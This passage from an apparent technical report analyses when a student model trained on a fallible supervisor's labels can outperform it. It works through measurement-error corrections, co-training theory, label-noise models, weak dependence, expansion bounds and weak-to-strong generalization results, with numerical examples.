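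The usual remedy is a validation sample, a random subset of cases that experts label properly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested this on descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained annotators had already sorted by policy topic. They had four OpenAI models sort the same bills, with a variety of prompts, and regressed the topics on facts about each bill's sponsor, such as party. In each trial, they drew 5,000 bills at random and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. The correction is to regress the model's labels on the predictor, then regress the model's errors on the same predictor among the 250 checked bills. Subtracting the second slope from the first removes the bias. In the exam example, the second regression would have a slope of 0.10 on length, and the subtraction would leave zero.

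Ludwig and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, predictor, model and prompt. Most of the uncorrected slopes were substantially biased. The corrected slopes were close to unbiased, and their confidence intervals covered the true value about as often as they should. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the flawed labels still added information. Results were similar with only 125 checked bills.

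### From coefficients to predictions

These corrections recover a coefficient, whereas a student has to give an answer for each case. Egami and colleagues, for example, replace each label with a machine prediction. Where an expert has checked the document, they subtract the prediction's error, scaled up to stand for the unchecked documents as well. If experts check one document in 50 and find that a predicted 1 should have been 0, that document's new label is 1 − 50 = −49. Such labels are right on average however biased the predictions are, which is all a regression needs, but −49 is not a useful answer for the document itself. A student also learns averages, so it could in principle train on these labels, but with so few checked cases it would need a very large amount of data to average out the noise.

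The economist also chooses the predictors. When estimating the slope on a sponsor's party, the economist only has to worry about errors that are related to party, given the other variables in the regression. A student that reads whole documents has thousands of predictors, and errors related to any of them are a concern.

Error in the outcome is a bigger problem for a student than error in the predictors, which matters less for a student than for an economist. If the measurements of X are as noisy after training as they were during it, the shrunken slope is the right one for prediction.

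Economists can also often get correct answers for some cases. Bound and colleagues recommend collecting them for a random portion of major surveys, and Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers who use language models as annotators have no good alternative to collecting them. A few hundred checked labels would also help detect whether a supervisor's errors are related to what the student sees. But if the supervisor is the best judge available, nobody may be able to check its labels.

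Without correct answers, the traditional way to correct for a badly measured predictor is to use an instrumental variable. This can be a second measurement that is related to the true value but not to the errors in the first. Ludwig and colleagues advise against relying on a second measurement made by asking a language model the same question in different words, or by asking a different model. A model's answers to different prompts are correlated, and different models are trained on much of the same text, so the second measurement is likely to repeat the errors of the first.

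## Conditional independence and the co-training theorem

Co-training relies on much the same property as an instrumental variable, but with two views of a case instead of two measurements. Blum and Mitchell proved in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) that a crude rule applied to one view can train an accurate classifier on the other without any correct labels, as long as the views are independent given the true answer. This result is the main theoretical support for withholding evidence from a student, so the kind of independence used in the proof matters.

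### Three kinds of independence

Three statements about the supervisor's evidence W, its label S and the student's view V are easy to confuse:

| Condition | Meaning in the example | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| W is independent of V given Y | To someone who knows whether a claim is true, its text reveals nothing about the research or the outlet | The correct ranking, if α + β is below 1 |
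| S is independent of V given Y | To someone who knows whether a claim is true, its text reveals nothing about the verdict | The correct ranking, if α + β is below 1 |
| W is independent of V | The text reveals nothing about the research or the outlet, even to someone who doesn't know whether the claim is true | Nothing |

If the evidence W is independent of the text given the truth, then so is the label S, because the supervisor computes S from W and perhaps some randomness unrelated to the text. The converse is false. Suppose British outlets use British spelling, so the text reveals the outlet's country, which is part of the evidence. If the supervisor ignores the country, and British outlets are as likely as others to have a good reputation, the spelling doesn't help predict the label.

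Independence of the label is enough for the student, because its score, β + (1 − α − β)η(v), ranks texts in the same order as η(v) as long as α and β are the same for every text.

If W and V were completely independent, the student could learn nothing from the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor stopped doing research and judged claims by reputation alone. Reputation is unrelated to the text or the truth in this example, so the supervisor would call half of the claims true whatever their text, and the student would give every claim a score of 0.5.

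Hiding a cue doesn't secure any of the three conditions by itself. Suppose 80% of claims from disreputable outlets have a headline in capitals, compared with 20% of claims from reputable ones, and that this holds for true and false claims alike. The student can't see the outlet, but it can see the headline:

| | Headline in capitals | Ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outlet is reputable | 20% | 80% |
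| True claims that the supervisor calls false (α) | 32% | 8% |
| False claims that the supervisor calls true (β) | 8% | 32% |

All three conditions now fail. The capitals are evidence about the outlet whether or not the truth of the claim is known, and they help predict the verdict even when it is known. If two claims are equally likely to be true but only one has a headline in capitals, the student's scores for them differ by 24 percentage points. When the student could see the outlet, its reputation moved the score by 40 points, so hiding it has removed less than half of the bias. The student gives 0.47 to a claim in capitals that is 65% likely to be true and 0.53 to a claim with an ordinary headline that is 35% likely to be true, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it is probably wrong about both.

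### From a weak cue to an accurate classifier

Blum and Mitchell wanted to find the home pages of university courses. They used two views of each web page: the text on the page and the text of the links that point to it. They assumed that either view alone is enough to determine whether the page is a course page, and that the two views are independent given the answer.

The starting point is what they call a weakly useful predictor, a rule that looks at one view and meets two requirements for some margin ε:

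- It answers "positive" in at least a share ε of cases.
- A case that it calls positive is more likely to be positive than a randomly chosen case, by at least ε.

The margin can be small, but not vanishingly small. For example, the rule might label a page a course page if it contains the word "handouts".

Theorem 1 then shows how to get an accurate classifier from this rule. The rule labels each page from its text, and a student that sees only the link text is trained on those labels. The student can learn from them if its learning method tolerates randomly flipped labels. In this report's terms, the rule is the supervisor, the page text is W and the link text is V, so this is the design with withheld evidence.

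The proof begins by finding the two noise rates. Let p be the share of pages that are positive, c the share that the rule calls positive, and q the share of those that really are positive. Bayes' rule gives

α = 1 − qc/p

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

Both c and q − p are at least ε, and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so α + β is at most 1 − 4ε². A weakly useful rule therefore has α + β below 1, so the student's ranking can't be reversed.

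The proof uses conditional independence only once, to ensure that α and β do not depend on the links. Blum and Mitchell assume it for all of the page text, but the proof needs it only for the rule's output.

α and β are usually unequal, whereas the standard theory of learning from flipped labels assumed equal rates. Lemma 1 makes the rates equal by adding noise. If β is larger than α, the learner flips each positive label to negative with probability (β − α)/(1 + β − α), which makes both rates β/(1 + β − α). This shared rate is below one half whenever α + β is below 1. If α is larger, the learner flips negative labels in the same way. If the rates are unknown, the learner tries every possible number of flips and compares the resulting classifiers on a separate test set.

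Now suppose half of all pages are course pages, a cue word appears on 10% of pages, and 80% of the pages with the word are course pages. Out of 1,000 pages:

| | Cue word present | Cue word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 80 | 420 |
| Other pages | 20 | 480 |

The rule misses 420 of the 500 course pages, so α is 0.84, and it wrongly accepts 20 of the 500 other pages, so β is 0.04. Its labels are right only 56% of the time, but a student can still learn from them because α + β is 0.88, which is less than 1.

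The student's score is 0.04 + 0.12η. Since the links determine whether a page is a course page, η is either 0 or 1, so each page gets a score of 0.04 or 0.16. If a phrase appears only in links to course pages, about 16 of every 100 pages with that phrase in their links will contain the cue word, compared with about 4 of every 100 pages of other kinds. With enough pages, the student can tell these groups apart even though most course pages in its training set have the wrong label.

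A student that used a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every page as "not a course page" and be wrong on half of them, which is worse than the cue word alone. With a cut-off of 0.10, it would get every page right. Lemma 1 instead flips four in nine of the negative labels to positive, which brings both noise rates to about 0.47. The scores become 0.47 and 0.53, so a cut-off of 0.5 works again. But the gap between the scores shrinks from 12 points to less than 7, so anyone who knows the rates would do better to leave the labels alone and move the cut-off.

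### Twelve labelled pages

Blum and Mitchell also tried co-training on 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. People had already sorted the pages, and 22% were course pages. In each of five trials, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 randomly chosen pages as a test set and gave the learner correct labels for only 12 of the rest, 3 of them course pages.

They trained one simple classifier on the page text and another on the link text. In each round, each classifier examined a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and picked the one it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. These pages joined the training set with the labels the classifier had given them, and both classifiers trained again. After 30 rounds, these were the average error rates on the test pages:

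| Classifier | 12 labelled pages only | With co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

For comparison, always answering "not a course page" gives an error rate of 22%. The combined classifier went from misclassifying about 29 test pages to about 13. The link classifier barely improved, which Blum and Mitchell attribute to the small number of words in links. A student whose view contains little information may also improve little, however good its training.

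Blum and Mitchell note that they tested only one target on one dataset, and that finding the cause of the improvement would take further experiments. The five trials also drew on the same 1,051 pages, so they are less informative than five separate datasets would be. The results show that unlabelled pages can help, but not that independence was the reason, because the experiment didn't compare more and less dependent views.

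The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly either. It started from 12 correct labels and passed labels back and forth between the views for 30 rounds, whereas in the theorem labels pass once from one view to the other, and the learner needs no correct labels beyond whatever established that the cue was useful. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester see no apparent relationship between the theorem and the algorithm. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) provides more relevant evidence. It reports that algorithms using a natural independent split of the features outperformed those that did not, and that an artificial split could sometimes help when there was no natural one.

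### Views that leave room for doubt

The text of a news claim rarely determines whether the claim is true, unlike the links to a page, which may determine what kind of page it is. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) extends the theorem to views that leave some doubt about the true label. The extension starts from a weakly useful classifier on one view and assumes that the views are independent given the true label. As the amount of unlabelled data grows, a suitable learner on the other view approaches the lowest error rate possible for that view.

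In exchange, they need a condition called mutual irreducibility, meaning that neither class looks like a mixture of the other class and something else. They show that this is equivalent to η coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. In the news example, some texts would have to make it practically certain that the claim is true, and others that it is false.

The ranking doesn't depend on this condition, but the cut-off does if the learner must estimate α and β from its highest and lowest scores. Suppose α and β are both 0.2, but the probability that a claim is true, given its text, never falls below 40%. The student's scores then run from 0.44 to 0.80. A learner that assumes mutual irreducibility will treat claims scored 0.44 as certainly false, estimate β as 0.44, and set its cut-off at 0.62. It will then answer "false" for every claim that is between 50% and 70% likely to be true. Blanchard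 and colleagues call their solution "maximal denoising" because it attributes as much of the uncertainty as possible to bad labels.

Even when the condition holds, the rates can be hard to estimate. In one of Blanchard and colleagues' tests on simulated waveforms, 10% of the negative labels and 25% of the positive ones were wrong. Estimating these shares from the lowest and highest scores gave 19% and 14%. A method based on the slope of the ROC curve came much closer, with 10% and 28%. Blanchard and colleagues note that other researchers had more success with the extreme scores, using different estimation techniques.

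### Why the assumption looks implausible

Blum and Mitchell first defend conditional independence on the grounds that different people write a page and the links to it. But they then say their own theorem shows why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all", and explain the reason in a footnote.

We can picture the problem by drawing a dot for every possible page text and every possible link text, and joining two dots with a line if the texts can occur together. Either text alone determines whether the page is a course page, so no line joins a course page's text to a link text for another kind of page. Under conditional independence, any course page's text can occur with any link text for course pages, and likewise for the other pages. The dots therefore form exactly two groups, with every page text joined to every link text in its group.

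Now suppose somebody has no labels and tries to sort the pages so that the two views always agree. Each group has to go into a single category, so there are only four possibilities: the right answer, the right answer with the names swapped, everything positive, and everything negative. The two categories could be found from the unlabelled pages alone, and the supervisor would only need to say which is which. *Supervised Learning and Co-training* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi) cites a proof that one labelled example is then sufficient, given enough unlabelled data.

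Darnstädt and colleagues also show that conditional independence reduces the number of labels needed even when there are no unlabelled data. If two views are independent within each class, and each leaves the learner unsure about 10% of the cases in that class, only 1% of the cases are unclear from both views. But they regard the assumptions behind co-training as idealised and unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

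But pages and links usually have much more in common than whether the page belongs to a course. Suppose half of all course pages are about physics and half are about history. Under conditional independence, a physics course page would be as likely to have links that mention history as links that mention physics. Dasgupta and colleagues use information theory to make the general point that any information the two views share must pass through Y. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so the page and its links could share at most one bit. They would normally share more than that through their subject and language alone.

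A more detailed Y leaves less dependence between the two views. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a phrase and the sentence around it. Once we know whether the phrase names a person, an organisation or a place, the exact name may reveal little more about the rest of the sentence. In sentences generated by a certain kind of formal grammar, the phrase and its context are exactly independent given the phrase's grammatical category. For real language, they consider the assumption approximately true at best. *Validating Co-Training Models for Web Image Classification* is more optimistic about text and images from the web, reporting measurements which suggest that conditional independence is likely to hold. Text and images may share less information than two pieces of text do, but measurements can also miss a dependence they weren't designed to find.

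The design with withheld evidence can tolerate some of this overlap, because it only requires the supervisor's label to be independent of the student's view. The page and its links can share a subject without harm, as long as the cue word is equally common on physics and history course pages. If the word appears on 24% of history course pages and 8% of physics ones, the average is still 16%, but a cut-off of 0.10 will reject every physics course page. This requirement is much weaker than the one Blum and Mitchell call implausible, but it is still strong. The supervisor may make mistakes, but its error rate must not vary with what the student sees.

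### A supervisor that leaves nothing to chance

Another objection is that a supervisor's mistakes aren't random. A rule written as code always gives the same answer to the same input, and so does a language model if it always picks its most likely answer. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that when the labels come from a weaker model, "there is no exogenous noise process" to corrupt them. Some cases get the wrong label every time. They conclude that class-conditional noise is the wrong model for this kind of supervision. Their analysis relies instead on expansion, a condition on how wrongly and rightly labelled cases neighbour each other, and includes Blum and Mitchell's set-up as a special case.

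The objection is correct when the student and the supervisor see the same input, which is the case it addresses. One example given with the objection is a rule that calls a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that reads the same reviews can learn the rule, including its mistakes.

When the student sees something else, the randomness comes from the evidence it can't see. The chance that the supervisor calls a true claim with text v false is

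α(v) = sum over w of P(W = w | Y = 1, v) × [1 if the supervisor calls w false, otherwise 0]

The supervisor's rule puts only zeros and ones into this sum, but the same text can come with different evidence, so the total can be anything from 0 to 1. If the evidence is independent of the text given the truth, the probabilities in the sum don't depend on v, and α is the same for every text. If the text contained all the evidence, only one w would be possible, and α(v) would be 0 or 1, as in the film review example.

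Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag had made this point two years earlier, in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022). They consider rules that label X-rays by searching the radiologist's notes for certain terms. The rules are deterministic, but the student sees only the X-ray. If the notes and the X-ray are independent given the diagnosis, the student faces class-conditional noise. They describe this assumption as very restrictive, and an X-ray and its notes may well both reflect details beyond the diagnosis, such as how severe the disease is.

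Their analysis also suggests when a supervisor should decline to answer. With m labels, of which a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives are wrong, their bound on the student's avoidable error is proportional to

1 / ((1 − a − b)√m)

In the news example, suppose half of the claims are true, so that a and b are both 0.2. If the supervisor labelled only the 60% of claims that it had researched, the student would have fewer labels, but all of them would be right, and the bound would fall by about 23%. This works only if the supervisor's choice of which claims to research is unrelated to the text, given whether each claim is true.

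A physics experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues shows the same arrangement in practice. They wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of the electrical pulse each produces in a detector. The labels came from the particle's time of flight. Gamma rays travel at the speed of light, so a particle that arrived within 5 nanoseconds counted as a gamma ray, and one that took between 45 and 55 nanoseconds counted as a neutron. The rule is deterministic, but it gives the wrong label when a stray particle happens to arrive in the wrong window. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that about 1% of the gamma-ray labels and 6% of the neutron labels were wrong, but had no true labels to check this against. Even here, the independence is probably only approximate, because a neutron's energy affects both its speed and its pulse.

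The reply to the objection depends on the student being unable to tell which evidence goes with which case. Pulses from many particles look much alike, but a news story may be unique. If a claim appeared in only one outlet and the student remembers the story from pretraining, it may know the outlet without being shown it. If it does, the supervisor's mistake on that claim is no more random to the student than to the supervisor.

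## When the two views are only partly independent

Exact independence is rarely realistic, but a student can still do better than its supervisor under several weaker conditions. Some keep the two views separate but limit how much they depend on each other. Others let the student see everything the supervisor saw, but require the supervisor's errors to be hard for the student to fit.

### Weak dependence

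One relaxation is weak dependence, which Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, in *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (2024), trace to Abney's *Bootstrapping* (2002). Two views are λ-weakly dependent if every piece of evidence w and every student's view v that can occur with a true answer y satisfy

P(w, v | y) ≥ λ × P(w | y) × P(v | y)

If λ is 1, this is conditional independence. If λ is 0.5, every pairing must occur at least half as often as it would under independence. It is as if a coin flip decided, for each case, whether to draw the evidence and the text independently or to link them in any way.

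Even λ = 0.5 can wipe out the student's advantage. Take the news supervisor with α = β = 0.2, and suppose for simplicity that a claim's text settles whether it is true. Half of the time, the evidence is independent of the text. The other half of the time, the supervisor is wrong about every claim on diet and right about everything else. Diet makes up a fifth of true claims and a fifth of false ones, so the supervisor is still wrong 20% of the time overall:

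| | Claims about diet | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong verdict | 60% | 10% |
| Student's score for a true claim | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Student's score for a false claim | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the student is wrong about every diet claim and right about the rest. Its error rate is 20%, the same as the supervisor's, whereas under exact independence it would have made no errors. It also ranks false diet claims above true ones.

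Weak dependence lets α and β vary from view to view, so Blum and Mitchell's one-step reduction to random noise no longer works. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that the method "fails immediately", because some views can have adversarially corrupted labels unless the supervisor is already good enough.

When the student's view determines the answer, every true case is guaranteed to outscore every false one only if λ is above 1/(2 − α − β). This threshold is 0.625 for the news supervisor and 0.89 for the rule that looked for one cue word on course pages, which had α = 0.84 and β = 0.04. A crude supervisor's evidence must therefore be much closer to independent of the student's view than a more accurate supervisor's.

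The one-step method still works under weak dependence if the supervisor confirms only some of the true claims and never confirms a false one. Balcan, Blum and Yang explain why in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004). Any kind of text that makes up a share s of all true claims makes up at least λs of the confirmed ones, so the student can't miss many true claims without missing some confirmed ones. If it misses 1% of the confirmed claims and λ is 0.5, it misses at most 2% of all true claims. The student's learning method must also never accept a false claim, which is a strong requirement.

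Other methods handle weak dependence by training a classifier on each view and making the two agree. If the two disagree on less than a fraction ε of cases, the pair is within 4ε/λ of the truth, of its exact opposite, or of giving every case the same answer. With 1% disagreement and λ = 0.5, the bound is 8%. Blum and Mansour (2017), in *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators Under Weak Dependence*, used this result to build the first efficient algorithm for linear classifiers. It needs only one labelled example, to tell which class is which, but the data must be centred at the origin and keep some distance from the boundary between the classes. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead ask for the correct label whenever the two classifiers disagree, since one of them must then be wrong. The number of labels this requires doesn't grow with the desired accuracy.

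Neither method fits the withheld-evidence design very well. Both assume that each view determines the answer, and both keep adjusting the classifier that reads the supervisor's evidence. In this design, the supervisor is fixed, and its evidence is sometimes only an outlet's reputation.

### Expansion

Weak dependence still requires every piece of evidence to appear sometimes with every text of the same class. For example, physics course pages would have to appear sometimes with links that mention history. Balcan and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition on how the two views connect.

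Suppose course pages cover four subjects, and each kind of page text can occur with two kinds of link:

| Page text | Links that can occur with it |
|---|---|
| Physics | "physics" or "chemistry" |
| Chemistry | "chemistry" or "biology" |
| Biology | "biology" or "medicine" |
| Medicine | "medicine" or "physics" |

All eight pairings are equally common. Weak dependence fails for every λ above zero, because a physics page never has a "biology" link. But labels can still spread. If a classifier on the page text recognises only physics pages, a classifier on the links can learn from it that "physics" and "chemistry" links point to course pages. The text classifier then learns to recognise chemistry and medicine pages. Next, the link classifier learns that "biology" and "medicine" links also point to course pages, and finally the text classifier learns to recognise biology pages. Under conditional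 independence, the first step would have reached all four kinds of link.

For the general definition, take any set of page texts and any set of links that the two classifiers are confident about. Among positive cases, the distribution is ε-expanding if

P(exactly one view is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

The cases on the left, where exactly one view is confident, are useful because one classifier can label them for the other. In the example, ε is 2/3 because the worst sets leave two pairings with exactly one confident view, three with both and three with neither. If physics and chemistry shared links only with each other, and biology and medicine did the same, ε would be zero and labels could not pass from one pair of subjects to the other.

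Expansion can hold even when the views are far from independent. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the first view is a list of d numbers, and the second is a copy with one randomly chosen number redrawn. Expansion still holds here, with ε on the order of 1/d. They prove that co-training succeeds under expansion as long as neither classifier is ever "confident but wrong", and that the number of rounds it needs grows as ε shrinks.

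A fallible supervisor violates that last condition, and errors can spread along the same connections as correct labels. Balcan and colleagues analyse this heuristically for the case where a share η of examples have views that point to different answers. Each time the coverage of positives doubles, the coverage of negatives roughly doubles and also grows by η times the positive coverage. With η at 1%, growing from 1% of the positives to 64% would bring in about 2% of the negatives. Once nearly all the positives are covered, accuracy can fall quickly.

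This kind of expansion doesn't much help a student that learns in a single pass from a fixed supervisor. In the course-page example, such a student would recognise only half of the links.

### Errors that are expensive to copy

Lang and colleagues (2024) use a form of expansion that needs neither two views nor repeated rounds. The student and supervisor can read the same text, and the supervisor's errors can be completely deterministic.

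Suppose a rule wrongly labels a favourable film review as negative, but correctly labels several paraphrases of it as positive. To copy the wrong label, a student must either treat the review differently from its paraphrases or get the paraphrases wrong too, which lowers its agreement with the rule. If the student tends to give similar texts the same answer, it may be easier for it to label the review positive than to copy the error.

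The formal version has three ingredients:

- Each case has a neighbourhood of similar cases, such as the fluent paraphrases of a text. If one case is a neighbour of another, the reverse also holds.
- A student is robust at a case if it gives the case and all its neighbours the same answer.
- Rightly labelled cases expand to wrongly labelled ones at a rate c if any group that makes up a share s of the former has neighbours among more than cs of the latter. Groups with a share of q or less are exempt.

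If c is 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled cases must have neighbours among more than 40% of the incorrectly labelled ones. The condition only has to hold for groups that the student could robustly get right, so whether it holds depends on the student as well as the data.

Write f for the student's answer. Among the positive cases that the supervisor labelled, Lang and colleagues prove that

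err(f, Y) ≤ err(f, S) + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × P(f is not robust)

The student's true error is therefore at most its disagreement with the supervisor, plus a share of the supervisor's error that shrinks as c grows, plus a penalty for lack of robustness. The same bound holds for negative cases with β in place of α. The bound holds only if the supervisor is right more often than not in each class, the exemption q is small enough, and the student fits the labels reasonably well.

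Without expansion, the best available bound on the true error is err(f, S) + α. With expansion, if α = 0.2 and c = 0.6, a perfectly robust student that disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of cases has a true error of at most 12%. A perfect copy of the supervisor would have a true error of 20% and no disagreement, so the expansion bound can hold only if the copy is not robust on at least 27% of cases. The bound therefore doesn't rule out imitation by a student that doesn't need to be robust.

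Robustness at every neighbour is a strong assumption for a neural network, because some small change to the input can usually make it give a wrong answer. Lang and colleagues extend the result to students that give most cases the same answer as most of their neighbours. Relaxing the assumption this way requires that the expansion not rely on a few rare neighbours.

### Where exact independence fits in

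Lang and colleagues recover the co-training theorem from a second bound, on cases that the supervisor declined to label. For positive cases and a perfectly robust student, it is

err(f, Y) on unlabelled cases ≤ max(q, [err(f, S) − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)])

where err(f, S) is again the disagreement on labelled cases. This bound needs the unlabelled cases to expand to the rightly and the wrongly labelled ones alike.

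Exact independence gives c = 1 and q = 0. To see why, call two cases neighbours if they look the same to the student. A student that never sees the evidence is then automatically robust. Under independence, any set of texts is equally common among rightly labelled, wrongly labelled and unlabelled positives, so it expands in full. The bound becomes

[err(f, S) − α] / (1 − 2α)

which is the earlier noise algebra in reverse. If the student's true error on positive cases is e, it disagrees with an independent supervisor at a rate of α + (1 − 2α)e, and solving for e gives the same expression.

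The guarantee weakens quickly as c falls. With α = 0.2 and 26% disagreement, it limits the student's error to 10% if c is 1, to 21% if c is 0.8, and to a useless 53% if c is 0.5. A student may still do well with a low c, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### "Incredible" and "horrible"

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor was a version of the two-word rule mentioned earlier. It chose a label by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if they tied. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

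To measure expansion, they generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model, and had GPT-4 write some paraphrases that contained the cue word matching the review's true sentiment. The student's results are the worst of five training runs:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that were wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
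| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the labels on positive ones. The bound predicted both results, since it was below the supervisor's error rate for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. On reviews that the rule had not labelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

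Unequal error rates may explain part of the difference between the classes. If the errors had been class-conditional, with α = 0.33 and β = 0.11, a student with a cut-off of 0.5 would have answered "positive" only when the review was at least 70% likely to be positive. It would have made few errors on negative reviews and many on positive ones, which is the pattern in the table.

The student's input included the words "incredible" and "horrible", though deleting them would have been a crude way to withhold the evidence. Lang and colleagues point out that a bag-of-words student, which sees only how often each word occurs, could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and none on any other word. It would then copy the rule exactly and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word. A linear classifier using SentenceBERT's representation could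 not isolate the two words so easily.

These experiments cover one rule and one main task, and the heuristic search for the worst-expanding group could have missed a worse one. Measuring expansion also requires true answers, to identify which labels are wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) provides a separate check by applying the bound to a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. It reports an upper limit of 0.32 on the error and an observed error of 0.17. The network beat its supervisor, but the bound is only a rough guide because it is nearly twice the observed error.

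Some related evidence comes from language models. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) reports that a student that corrected its teacher's labels was also less sensitive to small input changes than the methods it was compared with. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the lower sensitivity caused the corrections.

### Missing evidence and resistant representations

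A student can avoid a supervisor's error for two different reasons. In the news example, the student lacks the evidence that would predict the error. In the film example, a simple rule predicts every wrong label and the student has all the words needed to apply it, but the way it represents the reviews makes the rule hard to express.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, describe an intermediate case. A model can identify the make of a car in a photograph from its logo or its design. Suppose the supervisor relies on the design and the student relies on the logo. If the supervisor learned from a small, noisy sample, its errors will depend on the design and look like independent noise to the student, even though both models see the whole photograph. The student's reliance on the logo then serves the same purpose as withholding the design from it.

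In their linear model, the error that comes from noise in the supervisor's training data is proportional to

- d_w / n for the supervisor
- d_sw / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_sw) / n for the student

The supervisor uses d_w independent features and the student uses d_s, and d_sw measures how much the two sets overlap. The supervisor learned from n examples, then labelled N examples for the student. With d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_sw = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the supervisor's figure is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.01. Almost all of the student's figure comes from the shared features, so more labels from the same supervisor would barely reduce it. Dong and colleagues also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them.

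The model assumes that both networks can represent the task almost perfectly and the supervisor's errors come from a noisy sample. It doesn't cover a bias that the supervisor would have however much data it was trained on.

### What happens with a stronger student

More capacity, longer training and more labels can't make the supervisor's errors predictable on new cases if the student really lacks the evidence behind them. But if the student has that evidence and is only less likely to learn the errors, any of these changes might make it more likely to learn them.

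Much of the recent theory explains a student's resistance to its teacher's errors by some limit on the student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows how training the student for fewer steps or stopping early can filter out noise that the teacher had fitted. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw the same early improvement and later decline in language models.

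Other results suggest that larger students may be safer. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over the teachers that could have led to that student. Under squared loss, making the student larger can ensure that it does. Averaging should remove errors that vary between possible teachers, but not errors they all share. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that stronger pretrained models need fewer features for a given task, which could reduce their overlap with a weak supervisor. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer errors. A stronger student can find an error easier to represent and still prefer a simpler rule that avoids it, so strength alone doesn't determine whether a student copies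 its supervisor's errors.

Resistance can also reduce a student's error only so far. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues) shows for a broad class of models that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. Even with pretrained features, a strong student cannot reach a small error if its teacher is only slightly better than chance. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in the random-feature networks it studies, the student's error can at best scale as the square of the teacher's. Whether the student reaches that scaling, improves less or doesn't improve at all depends on when training stops and what the student has to learn.

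Under exact independence there is no such limit, since even the course-page rule, which was right only 56% of the time, could train a perfect classifier. The two results aren't directly interchangeable, because one is for idealised classification and the other for idealised regression. But together they suggest that withholding evidence helps most when the supervisor is poor, provided the student can't infer the evidence from what it still sees. A stronger student is more likely to infer it.

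## Separating the two views in language tasks

Separating the two views is harder in language tasks than in particle physics, where one instrument can measure a particle's pulse and another its time of flight. A text usually comes in one piece from one writer, so almost any way of dividing it leaves two parts that share more than the true answer. To withhold evidence from the student, one could delete the words that produced the label, find two separate documents about the same thing, or give the supervisor notes and tools that the student never gets.

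Language researchers knew of the underlying problem by 2008, when Reidsma and Carletta published *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They simulated annotators who disagreed with one another. A learner tolerated quite unreliable labels if the disagreement looked like random noise, but if it followed a pattern, the learner picked up the pattern along with the task, which inflated its scores.

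### Deleting the words that produced the label

The simplest supervisor for text is a list of symbols or words. In *Twitter Sentiment Classification using Distant Supervision* (2009), Go, Bhayani and Huang labelled tweets "positive" if they contained a happy emoticon and "negative" if they contained a sad one. They removed the emoticons before training, because leaving them in made two of the three kinds of classifier they tested less accurate.

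The remaining errors look random only if people in the same mood choose their emoticons independently of their words. That is probably not quite true. If people add a smile to "thanks" out of politeness, whatever their mood, a student that never sees an emoticon will still learn that "thanks" is a happy word.

*Using Anchors to Estimate Clinical State without Labeled Data* (Halpern, Choi and colleagues, 2014) made this kind of condition explicit for medical records. An "anchor" is an entry that almost guarantees that the patient has a medical condition and that, among patients who have it, is unrelated to the rest of the record. Since hardly anyone without the medical condition has the anchor, β is close to zero. The student's score is then (1 − α)η, which ranks patients correctly even if the anchor is missing for most patients who have the medical condition. An insulin prescription is a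 poor anchor for diabetes if doctors prescribe insulin mostly in severe cases, because α is then higher for mild cases and the student may rank an obvious mild case below a doubtful severe one.

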